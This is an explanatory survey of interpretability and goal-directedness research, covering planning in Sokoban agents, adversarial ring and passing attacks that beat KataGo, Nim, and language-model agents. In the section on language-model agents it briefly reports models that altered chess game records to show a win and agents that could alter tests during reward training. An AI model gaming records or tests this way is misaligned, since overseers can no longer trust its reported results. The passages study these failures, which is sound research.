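Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked target squares. Bush and colleagues used a version with four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push into a corner can make the level impossible to solve.

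Their agent learned by reinforcement over 250 million steps, with no built-in search or model of how boxes move. It is a recurrent network, which keeps internal activations from one step to the next and updates them three times before each action. Earlier researchers had noticed that agents of this design solve more levels when they get extra time before acting, as a planner would. This doesn't prove that the agent plans, because a network that doesn't plan might also benefit from extra computation. Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside the network for each part of their definition of planning.

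The researchers first trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off it and in which direction. Each prediction had five possible values, the four directions and "never". The probes were far more accurate when given the agent's activations than when given the board itself. A probe needed only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for a square, so the agent keeps its predictions about each square at the matching place in its network. When the predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

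The researchers then watched these routes develop. The agent extends several at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels it first forms a short route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. In others, it changes which box will go to which target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which allowed 15 updates, its plans became steadily better predictions of what it later did. The revised routes suggest that the agent evaluates its plans, but they are the least conclusive evidence because an outside observer has to interpret them.

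The third line of evidence comes from interventions. The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, in which the agent normally takes the short one. They then edited its activations using the directions the probes had learned, adding the direction for "never" along the short route and the direction for the first step at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates for edits to each of the network's three layers, with the rates for random edits of similar size in brackets.

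| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| The path of a box | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The researchers supplied only the first step of the long route, and the agent worked out the rest. That is hard to explain if the arrows merely accompany decisions made elsewhere in the network. Simple rules based on the current board would also have kept favouring the short route, because the board had not changed.

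The plans also appeared in training at about the same time as the benefit from extra computation. Bush and colleagues tested copies of the agent saved every million steps over the first 50 million steps of training. Copies in which the probes worked well tended to solve more additional levels when made to wait before acting.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how a recurrent network plans in Sokoban. This network was also trained by reinforcement learning and had no built-in model of the game. It stores its plans in what they call path channels, each assigned to a direction. When a channel is highly active at a square, a box that arrives there will be pushed in that channel's direction. The connections between the channels encode how each action changes a position, so the network has learned part of a model of the game.

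Those connections extend a route one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. At an obstacle, the network inserts a negative value, which the same connections carry back along the route. This erases the last few steps and lets an alternative route form, a technique programmers call backtracking. The same mechanism could plausibly explain how the other Sokoban agent revises its routes, though the two studies may not have examined exactly the same network.

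The Sokoban results fit the definition of planning more completely than the chess results do. Sokoban may have made this easier because its rules are local. A network that stores information square by square can extend a route using only neighbouring squares. In chess, pieces can move across the board in one turn, and an opponent can interfere with every plan.

### From planning to having a goal

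A system that evaluates plans needs a standard for ranking their outcomes. If that standard is an internal state that determines which plan the system follows, the system has a represented goal. Evidence of planning should therefore count as some evidence of a goal, and as stronger evidence when it shows how the system evaluates plans as well as how it forms them.

Most of the evidence on Leela concerns how it forms plans. The network represents the rook's future move to h4 and uses that representation in choosing the knight sacrifice. Nobody in these studies identified a state that marks the resulting checkmate as good. The Sokoban networks build routes backwards from the target squares, so the targets help determine the plan fairly directly.

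One objection is that the network's look-ahead may serve only to predict moves. Leela's policy was trained to predict which moves a search would visit, and a rook's ability to give checkmate on h4 strongly suggests that the search will choose the knight sacrifice. Look-ahead could improve these predictions without the network having a goal of winning, just as a chess commentator might calculate the whole combination to predict a grandmaster's next move without caring who wins.

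The objection is weaker for the Sokoban agents because they learned from reward, not by predicting anyone's moves. Still, working backward from target squares might be a fixed routine that happens to solve levels, with no separate state that represents the outcome and could have been different.

Researchers could help answer both versions of the question by changing the represented goal and checking whether the plan changes to match. In Sokoban, they could edit the activations at an empty square so that the network represents it as a target, and cancel one of the real targets in the same way. If the agent then formed a route to the false target, went around obstacles and left a box there, the edited activations would be working as a goal. If it only wandered or got stuck, the edit might have damaged the network. Bush and colleagues' experiments with long and short routes do not test this,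 because they changed only the route. An intervention counted as successful only if every box still ended up on a real target.

A chess version would need an internal state that marks some outcomes as better than others for the player to move. Reversing that state should make the network lose skilfully, not just play badly, by moving its own king into checkmates that the opponent can hardly avoid giving. Sandmann and colleagues' steering is a partial step. It changed what the network favoured, and the network often responded with accurate attacking moves. But a preference for safety concerns how to play, and the edit did not establish whether anything in the network represents the result of the game.

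A setting for what the player wants would meet the definition of a represented goal even if the network acquired it by learning to predict someone else. A good enough predictor might contain such a setting, and changing it would change the plan it predicts. Badanin's chess network already switches between styles when its written instructions change. Someone who accepts the commentator comparison could still say, after a successful test, that the network is only predicting a player, but this would not be an objection to its having a represented goal.

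## What the defeats of superhuman programs show

KataGo normally beats the best human players, but researchers have trained opponents that beat it while playing Go so poorly that a novice can beat them. People who very much want to win also lose, so whether these defeats suggest that KataGo isn't trying to win depends on why it lost.

A program that throws away a won game may have been aiming to win but misjudged the position. If so, its forecast of the outcome should be wrong before the blunder, and it should play better once that forecast is correct, for instance because its search has gone deep enough to find the loss.

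The program may instead have been pursuing something that usually goes with winning, such as holding a lot of territory, which would be a case of goal misgeneralisation. If so, the blunder should gain more territory, and the program should make similar choices in other positions. The clearest evidence would be a program that correctly predicts that it will lose and still plays for territory.

Alternatively, the program may have only a set of patterns, none of which fits the position. If so, small changes to the board that make no difference to the game should change its evaluation, and training on one example of the mistake should do little to correct it in other examples.

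In a program like KataGo, these explanations can overlap, because a failed pattern in the network or a tendency to overrate territory would also mislead the search. A confident forecast before a defeat shows that the program didn't choose moves it predicted would lose, but it doesn't explain where the forecast went wrong.

### A ring of stones

Go players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last of its liberties, the empty points next to it.

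This invented example shows part of a board, with X for Black, O for White and dots for empty points:

```
.  O  O  .  O  O  .
O  X  X  X  X  X  O
O  X  O  O  O  X  O
O  X  O  .  O  X  O
O  X  O  O  O  X  O
O  X  X  X  X  X  O
.  O  O  O  O  O  .
```

Black's 16 stones form a ring around eight white stones, and more white stones surround the ring from outside. The ring has one liberty, the gap in the top row. If White moves next, it can capture all 16 stones by playing in the gap, but if Black moves first, it can play in the centre and capture the eight white stones inside, which gives the ring plenty of new liberties.

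In real games the ring is larger and looser, and the fight over it lasts much longer. In one game from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, White began to surround KataGo's stones at move 74. KataGo could have saved them and won by a huge margin until White played move 189, but it didn't, and it lost the whole group. The Go expert on the research team thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move.

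### Training an attacker

The researchers found this weakness by training a second network, the attacker, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The method resembled AlphaZero's, but the attacker played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker started from random weights and faced increasingly strong versions of KataGo. Its training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

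The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human when it uses 4,096 search visits per move. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. The attacker still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker is a weak player against people. It ranked at about the level of a novice in more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server, and a member of the research team who was new to Go also beat it. It therefore beats KataGo by exploiting something specific to that program.

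People can exploit the same weakness. The team's Go expert studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on KGS at the time, which was based on KataGo. The expert also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat virtually any opponent. Other players have since used rings to beat several other leading Go programs, so the weakness does not depend on an exact sequence of moves or on one network.

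### Forecasts before the collapse

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate then fell sharply, often one move before the attacker captured the ring. KataGo was evidently not knowingly sacrificing the game for some other goal.

The blunder also serves no other obvious goal. KataGo's search gives some weight to points, but a player who loses a large ring loses many points. A program that pursued only territory, or only the survival of its stones, would have had just as much reason to defend the ring.

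More search often corrected the mistake. The researchers picked ten positions from games against an earlier version of the attacker, each at KataGo's last chance to win. With the 1,600 visits it had used in those games, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. It preferred a winning move in five of them after 50,000 visits and in eight after 500,000. We would expect this from a program that aims to win, once its search finds the danger, but we would expect the same from a program that aims for points.

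The fully trained attacker learned to set deeper traps. In games against KataGo with ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 8.4 moves before it, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move every time. A large enough error in the network can probably steer the search away from the moves that would reveal it.

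The most informative test compared nearly identical boards. In one pair, swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones broke the ring but left the score, the liberties, the best moves and the fate of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently. The network was responding to the ring itself. A preference for territory can't explain the difference, because both boards offer the same amount.

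The difference was most visible in two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 of the network. Each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Moving a stone had no such effect when the ring was already broken. The same channels changed when KataGo later trained on ring positions. The researchers compared activations without editing them, so they don't know whether these channels cause the misjudgement or only reflect an error made in earlier layers.

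David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. On this hypothesis, information about a group's liberties spreads through the network from stone to stone, and in a ring it returns to where it started. The network wouldn't distinguish these liberties from new ones, so it would count them again. To use invented numbers, it might rate a ring with three liberties as safe as a group with nine. This would explain KataGo's great confidence in doomed rings, but the comparison of activations doesn't test it directly.

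Surviving an attack can also mislead an observer. At one stage of its training, the attacker was consistently beating the latest KataGo network playing without search, while its results against a much older and weaker network were getting worse. The Go expert reviewed the games and concluded that the older network probably didn't recognize the trap either. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do, and some happened to save the threatened group.

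### Passing in a lost position

The researchers' first attack instead relied on how Go games end and are scored. A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. People then usually agree on which stones can't avoid capture and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these games omit that step, so if a few stray enemy stones remain in a player's territory, the empty points around them don't count for that player.

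The attacker secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. When KataGo played without search, it passed, and the attacker then passed too and won on the count. This happened in 247 of 250 games. After its last move, KataGo always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points, although it was one move away from losing by about 86.

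KataGo ended a game that it was losing under the rules in use. It had trained on those rules, along with others, and its network receives the current rules as an input. Some people argued that KataGo had followed human custom and deserved to win, but the researchers had switched off its optional features for human-style play.

Still, winning under human-style counting predicts the pass rather well, and so would a large predicted margin. The passing attack is therefore a better candidate than the ring for a case where KataGo learned a goal that usually goes with winning. The researchers prefer a simpler explanation, that KataGo's forecasts fail because these boards look so unlike its self-play games. Comparing its forecasts for the same board under different scoring rules might help decide between the two explanations.

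A little search made the attack much less effective. An attacker that won every game against KataGo without search won only 15% when KataGo used eight visits per move, and it could no longer exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more. An attacker that predicted KataGo's search more accurately did better at eight visits but won only 8% at 16. Search can try two passes in a row, which end the game, and use the true result under the rules instead of the network's mistaken forecast. So whatever the policy had learned to aim at, the full program stopped passing once its search found that passing lost. The capture of a ring is usually too many moves away for search to reach.

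The researchers then added a hand-written rule that prevented KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The passing attacker lost all 1,600 games against this version. The researchers discovered the ring attack when they trained a new attacker against the repaired program.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training. He selected them by hand, often pairing similar groups with different numbers of liberties, and about 0.08% of self-play games started from them. KataGo gradually became almost immune to the original attacker. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against a May 2023 network using 4,096 visits.

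In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on newer networks and tried two other defences. The table gives results for some of the attackers they trained.

| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
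| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different network architecture | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% comes from a new attack that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo lets the attacker capture two of its stones and then needs to take one stone back, but that move is illegal because it would recreate an earlier position. One of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life, and KataGo's position collapses. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. Giving up the two stones would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule, so it doesn't look like skilful play towards another goal. KataGo also resists this attack better when it searches more.

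For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues repeatedly trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo won most games against every attacker it had trained against, if it used at least a little search. The ninth attacker still beat it with a ring built around an unusually small group of stones. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's total training computation, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096, so the defence helped. It also made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary play. The original network won 66% of its games against the hardened one when both used 4,096 visits.

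The third defence changed the network's architecture, another possible cause of the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information mainly from neighbouring points. Its developer had proposed that such a network learns a local way to judge whether a group is safe, and that this method fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it matched top human players with 32,768 visits per move. An attacker adapted to the new program still beat it with rings. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against such a network, won 2.5% of its games when the program used 512 visits.

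Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness, although a deeper transformer might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. Rings are rare in ordinary games, and a copy of KataGo that also misjudges them has no reason to steer towards them, so neither side gets many chances to learn that a ring can be captured.

The defences also help to distinguish a wrong goal from missing knowledge. In *CoinRun*, moving the coin in a small share of training levels made agents much more likely to go for coins in general. Training on rings made KataGo better at the rings it had seen, but small variations could still beat it. These variations look nearly the same to a human player, and an amateur can defend against all of them. If KataGo had been pursuing the wrong goal and then learned the right one, it should have improved on all rings at once. Its uneven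 progress looks more like learning one pattern at a time, with some carry-over, since the improved networks took more computation to beat.

### Simple rules that networks apply unreliably

A ladder is one of the first tactics that Go players learn. One player chases a few stones diagonally across the board, and each side has only one sensible move per turn. The chase can last for dozens of moves, but a beginner can predict the result by checking whether the diagonal reaches the edge or another stone of the chased player's color. Go networks often misjudge ladders, especially early in a game, and sometimes even with thousands of search visits. KataGo avoids most of these errors because a hand-written routine works out ladders and passes the result to the network. Its good play in ladders is therefore poor evidence that its network has learned to read them.

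*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* includes a constructed position that Black can win by following a single rule. Black has several separate columns of stones and wins by joining them all. If White plays between two columns, Black must connect those two immediately. Otherwise, Black can connect any two. When KataGo plays itself from this position, Black loses 40% of the time.

The 40% doesn't mean that KataGo usually ignores the rule. In a made-up example, a player who needs 50 correct replies in a row and gets each one right 99% of the time will succeed in only $0.99^{50} \approx 61\%$ of games. A habit that almost always produces the right move can work very well for a program in ordinary games, where one mistake rarely matters so much.

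### Nim and parity

Nim has a complete mathematical solution, so every move can be checked. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

The solution uses binary numbers. Take five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 counters:

| Heap | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
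| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A player who leaves an even number of ones in every column can always win. Here the columns for 8, 2 and 1 contain an odd number of ones. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9 (1001), which leaves 2 (0010) and makes every column even.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and gave it this position (*Impartial Games*, 2022). Its policy assigned a probability of 97.4% to taking eight counters from the heap of 9, a losing move. The value estimate correctly rated the resulting position as almost certainly lost. Yet after more than four million simulations, the search had given the winning move only about 0.0002% of its visits.

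Neural networks have difficulty learning parity, which is whether a number is odd or even, from examples. If one heap in a Nim position is hidden, the rest may give no clue about who is winning, whereas a chess position with a corner of the board covered usually still allows a reasonable guess. A network can improve gradually at chess by picking up partial clues, but partial clues about parity are often useless. Self-play adds to the difficulty because the network learns from the results of games that contain mistakes, so many positions get the wrong label.

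Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which can get the best result from the normal starting position against any opponent, from an expert, which finds the best move in every legal position. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by removing the heap of two. After that, every move takes a single counter, so neither player has a real choice. A program can therefore become a champion by memorising one opening move. An expert must also handle positions with the heap of two and any number of single counters, where the right move depends on whether that number is odd or even.

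In the main experiments, games started with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on. After training, the program's value estimate correctly classified positions as winning or losing about 90% of the time with five heaps and a little over 60% of the time with six. With seven heaps, it did little better than guessing, even though the program's rating against its own earlier versions had risen for much of its training. A program can therefore beat its earlier versions even if its estimate of who is winning is almost useless in most positions.

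Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments meant to show that parity was the obstacle. When they replaced the network with lookup tables in the five-heap game, the policy became about twice as accurate, though the value estimate hardly changed. In the other experiment, they gave each player separate heaps, so that the best plan was to take one counter at a time. The network learned this within ten rounds of training, but the comparison is less convincing than it looks because the new game is far easier in every way. The programs were also small, and Zhou and Riis don't claim that no network or training method could master Nim.

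The reward in these experiments was correct, and the search favoured winning, as it does in chess. The programs played badly because their networks had not learned which moves win. A similar problem can arise in chess. Zhou and Riis built a chess position that imitates a small game of Nim, and Leela's policy gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%. But the value estimate favoured the winning move, and the search switched to it after examining three positions.

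### Go endgames with known answers

Most Go positions are too complicated to solve, but some endgames split into small separate areas that a program can analyse exactly. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compared KataGo's moves with perfect play in such endgames. The hardest set was 22 published problems in which White, moving first, can win by only half a point, so a move that is even slightly too small loses the game.

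KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58.2% of these problems without search and in 73.6% with 100 visits. On 126 easier positions from perfectly played games, it scored 94.3% without search and 98.3% with 100 visits. Husna and Müller then had it play games against the perfect solver, using 500 visits per move. It kept its win in 90.8% of the games that started from the perfectly played positions, and in all of the games from another set of endgames.

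KataGo also made mistakes in these positions, which nobody had designed to exploit it. Many involved long corridors of territory, where several moves have almost the same value. KataGo often chose a simple capture that was worth slightly less than the best move. It seems to estimate value only roughly, which is good enough in most games but not when half a point decides the game.

As Husna and Müller increased the number of search visits, the strong network's success rate rose at first, then declined. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one, because it gave good and bad moves alike a high chance of winning. Leela's last layer also discards winning moves, but here the search caused the switch.

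Husna and Müller also compared two standards of perfect play, a strict one that accepts only the move that improves the position most and a looser one that accepts any winning move. On one set of 345 positions, the strong network without search met the looser standard every time but the strict one only 72.8% of the time. They suggest that KataGo mainly learns to find a winning move and learns less about small differences between moves.

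That would fit a goal of winning better than a goal of maximizing points. However, every move that meets the stricter standard also meets the looser one, so any program must score at least as well on the looser standard. Even a program that chose at random among winning moves would score higher on it. Only positions where extra points put the win at risk can distinguish the two goals, and only if KataGo judges both the points and the risk correctly.

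## Language-model agents trained by imitation and then by reward

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as the command "move left" or an edit to a computer program. It then reads the result and writes its next command. Its training resembles AlphaGo's, which started with human games and then used reward. The model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of mostly human-written text. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of outputs that succeed at tasks.

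Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, give an example of the second stage. They took a 32-billion-parameter model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning and gave it broken programs to repair. The model could run commands and edit files before submitting a repair. The reward was +1 if the repaired program passed all its tests and −1 otherwise, regardless of how elegant the repair was.

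Imitation training could give a model many goals to draw on without committing it to any of them. A model can better predict how a sales pitch or a letter of complaint continues if it represents what the writer wants, much as a network trained only on game transcripts represents how strong the players are. Reward training could then favour one of these goals, such as getting a program to work.

Training by reward could also favour something that only correlates with success. Wei and colleagues restore the original test files before scoring a repair, because an agent might otherwise alter the tests instead of fixing the bug. They also delete the project's history, where the model might find the correct code. With these precautions, tampering with the tests earns nothing, but a model that aims at working software and one that aims at passing tests still earn the same reward wherever the tests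 are thorough. Training by reward also may not erase what the model learned by imitation, since Brown and Young's maze agents kept some preference for features they had earlier learned to seek.

### A goal stated in the prompt

The prompt is the text a model receives before it acts, and it usually states a goal. AlphaZero's network has no such input. Training may therefore have given a language model a general tendency to pursue whatever goal the prompt states, rather than a particular goal. Such a model would try to win or lose at chess depending on the prompt. To distinguish this tendency from a goal learned in training, researchers have to change the goal in the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

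Arghal and colleagues studied how well GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, pursues a goal given in its prompt. The model saw a whole grid drawn in text, with walls, its own position and a goal square, and moved one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to maze-like.

The model did worse as the task got harder. The share of its moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. It made no mistakes in open grids of any size, but in the most maze-like grids it was right 66.6% of the time. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This test would have revealed a fixed habit like the maze mouse's run to the top right corner.

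Objects that only looked like goals did affect the model. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third test, the model had two equally short routes and took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% without a key, but with about 100 runs of each kind, the difference could be due to chance.

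Langosco and colleagues' agents also collected useless keys, but they had trained in mazes where keys were scarce and useful. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that GPT-OSS-20B learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. If so, the goal of collecting keys comes from outside the task.

### The agent's map and plan

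Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it started writing out its reasoning. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe identified only 39.1% of the squares correctly. A probe with a hidden layer, which can detect more complicated patterns, identified 75.7%. The reconstructed maps miss many walls and tend to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal. Still, the most likely square for the goal or the agent was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids.

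Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the written reasoning and 66.5% after it. The accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%, perhaps because the activations by then mainly carry the information needed for the next move. Longer plans were hard to decode at either point. At best, the probe got the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat here because a route often continues in the same direction for several steps.

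An agent with an inaccurate map can make a wrong move while still trying to reach its goal. The researchers therefore worked out the best moves on each reconstructed map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on its own map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that many of the model's failures come from errors in its map.

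This evidence is weaker than the percentages may suggest. The model's moves fitted the real grids slightly better than the reconstructed ones (about 87%), so the probe's map is no better a guide to the model's moves than the real grid. Because two of the four possible moves are often optimal, some mistakes would match a slightly misplaced goal by chance. The fit rose above that for the real grid when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but extra candidates also make a match more likely.

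Activation patching did not settle whether the model uses the map. The researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's moves only when they patched every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or immediately before the move. Replacing everything the model computed about the grid is close to giving it a different grid. Patching a single layer had no effect at the points in the text where the probes had decoded the map. Bush and colleagues gave much better evidence of an internal state that guides action when they edited the Sokoban agent's plan and this changed where the boxes went.

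### Ability that a model does not use

A wrong map is one innocent explanation for a poor result, and lack of skill is another. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove skill from the measurement. They compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

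$R$ is the result of the task. A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, so even a weak model can score 1. A score of 0 means that the model did no better than random choice.

In one task, the model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. For a 10 cm block the typical error is 1 cm, and averaging four measurements halves it. The researchers first test how well the model measures by asking it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of that size and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The model's score is its improvement over random pairs divided by the simulated builder's improvement. For example, if random pairs average 15 cm, the simulated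 builder reaches 16.8 cm and the model reaches 16.2 cm (invented numbers), the score is $1.2/1.8 \approx 0.67$.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most scored below 1, especially on tasks that required gathering information. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and continued without doing so. The length of the text the models had to track did not explain the drop.

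The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, so the score seems to measure something fairly stable about a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement did not bring it close to using its full abilities.

A model with a low score may still have a strong goal, because the measure covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal effectively. The results also come from an older generation of models. The researchers left out models that reason at length before they act, because these often invented the environment's replies.

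The two studies' methods would assess the same mistake differently. If a model measures each block once and then stacks the two that seem tallest, Arghal and colleagues' comparison would count the move as consistent with what the model represents, because the model acted sensibly on its own estimates. Everitt and colleagues' score would fall, because the model could have had better estimates. In the grid world nothing was hidden, so the model had no information to gather. When an agent does have to gather information, acting consistently on its beliefs is not enough to show that it is pursuing the goal.

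### Current strength at chess

Strong chess engines can grade every move, which makes it easier to tell weak play from play towards another goal. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, on the website chessbenchllm, estimates language models' strength from their games. These are some of its figures from mid-November 2026. "High" and "medium" refer to how much reasoning the model may write before it moves.

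| Player | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 1430 | 1277–1582 | 39 |
| GPT-5.1 (no reasoning) | 487 | 373–600 | 59 |
| Random moves | 400 | fixed | – |

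The best models are therefore stronger than most club players but far weaker than AlphaZero. The top-rated model that does not reason before moving is GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, which outranks many later models that are far more capable in general. About half of the 141 entries rank below the program that moves at random. Illegal moves are probably part of the reason. GPT-4's first attempt at a move, for example, was legal only 86.9% of the time.

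Given the same request to play chess, GPT-5.1 gains more than 900 points when it can reason in writing. So a language model that plays weakly may have skill that it could not use without written reasoning.

Some language models that researchers told to win have changed the game's records instead of playing better. This suggests that their behavioural goal was closer to "make the record show a win" than to "win by good play". Changing the records takes some skill, so the behaviour isn't a loss of competence. Training could easily produce such a goal, because a reward based on the recorded result is the same for a forged win as for an honest one unless someone protects the record, as Wei and colleagues did with the test files. But a model might also do this without having learned a wrong goal in training, if it takes the instruction to win literally and the prompt doesn't say which means are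 permitted. AlphaZero could not have changed the records, because legal moves were the only actions available to it.

### Explanations of chess moves

Language models can also produce written explanations of their moves. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* largely accepts such explanations, reporting that the written thoughts of its Gemini 3 models reveal strategic reasoning about pawn structure, king safety and piece mobility. The models do write about these concepts, but that doesn't establish whether the written reasoning determines the move.

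Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, built a model called QUEEN that does both well enough to examine this. QUEEN has 4 billion parameters and a rating of 2697, close to the 2730 of the median grandmaster on Lichess. On the same scale Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071. (The figure for Sol is almost 500 points above chessbenchllm's, while the two sources nearly agree about Gemini, so ratings of language models still depend a good deal on the set-up.)

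QUEEN joins a general language model to a Leela network, whose activations the language model can consult as it writes. Its training contains no reward. After learning to answer questions about the board and studying several thousand explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, it improved in seven rounds, each of which worked like this:

1. For a given position, QUEEN proposes three moves and writes an analysis of the position after each one, including a numerical evaluation.
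2. A fixed rule picks the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest evaluation.
3. A second language model merges the three analyses into a single explanation of why that move is best.
4. QUEEN learns to write the merged explanation directly from the original position.

Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over these rounds. Like AlphaZero's policy, QUEEN imitates the results of a search, and the preference for winning comes from the rule that compares the numbers.

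The explanations in QUEEN's training data therefore justify a move already chosen by arithmetic. The instructions to the second model forbid it to pick another move, even if the prose makes one sound better. The reasons still come from analysis of the lines that produced the numbers, so they aren't arbitrary.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether QUEEN just copies Leela's top move and then adds a reason. In 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. So it isn't just repeating Leela's policy, but it could still choose moves in some other way that its explanations don't describe.

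The quality of QUEEN's explanations also suggests that at least some of its stated reasons are probably not what makes it choose well. In ordinary positions, its recommended move avoided a serious mistake 97.1% of the time, but a language-model judge gave its use of chess concepts only 2.76 out of 5. A score of 3 means the analysis is generally right but has serious errors, such as a "fork" that attacks only one piece. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61, though it was also the judge. If QUEEN's moves depended on the concepts it names, errors like these should lead to more bad moves than it makes.

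A researcher could test whether a written reason affects QUEEN's recommended move by editing the reason. For example, if QUEEN has written that a knight on f6 defends the king, the researcher could change the text to say that the knight is pinned. The reason has an effect if QUEEN then recommends a move that exploits the pin, but not if the move stays the same whatever edits the researcher makes.

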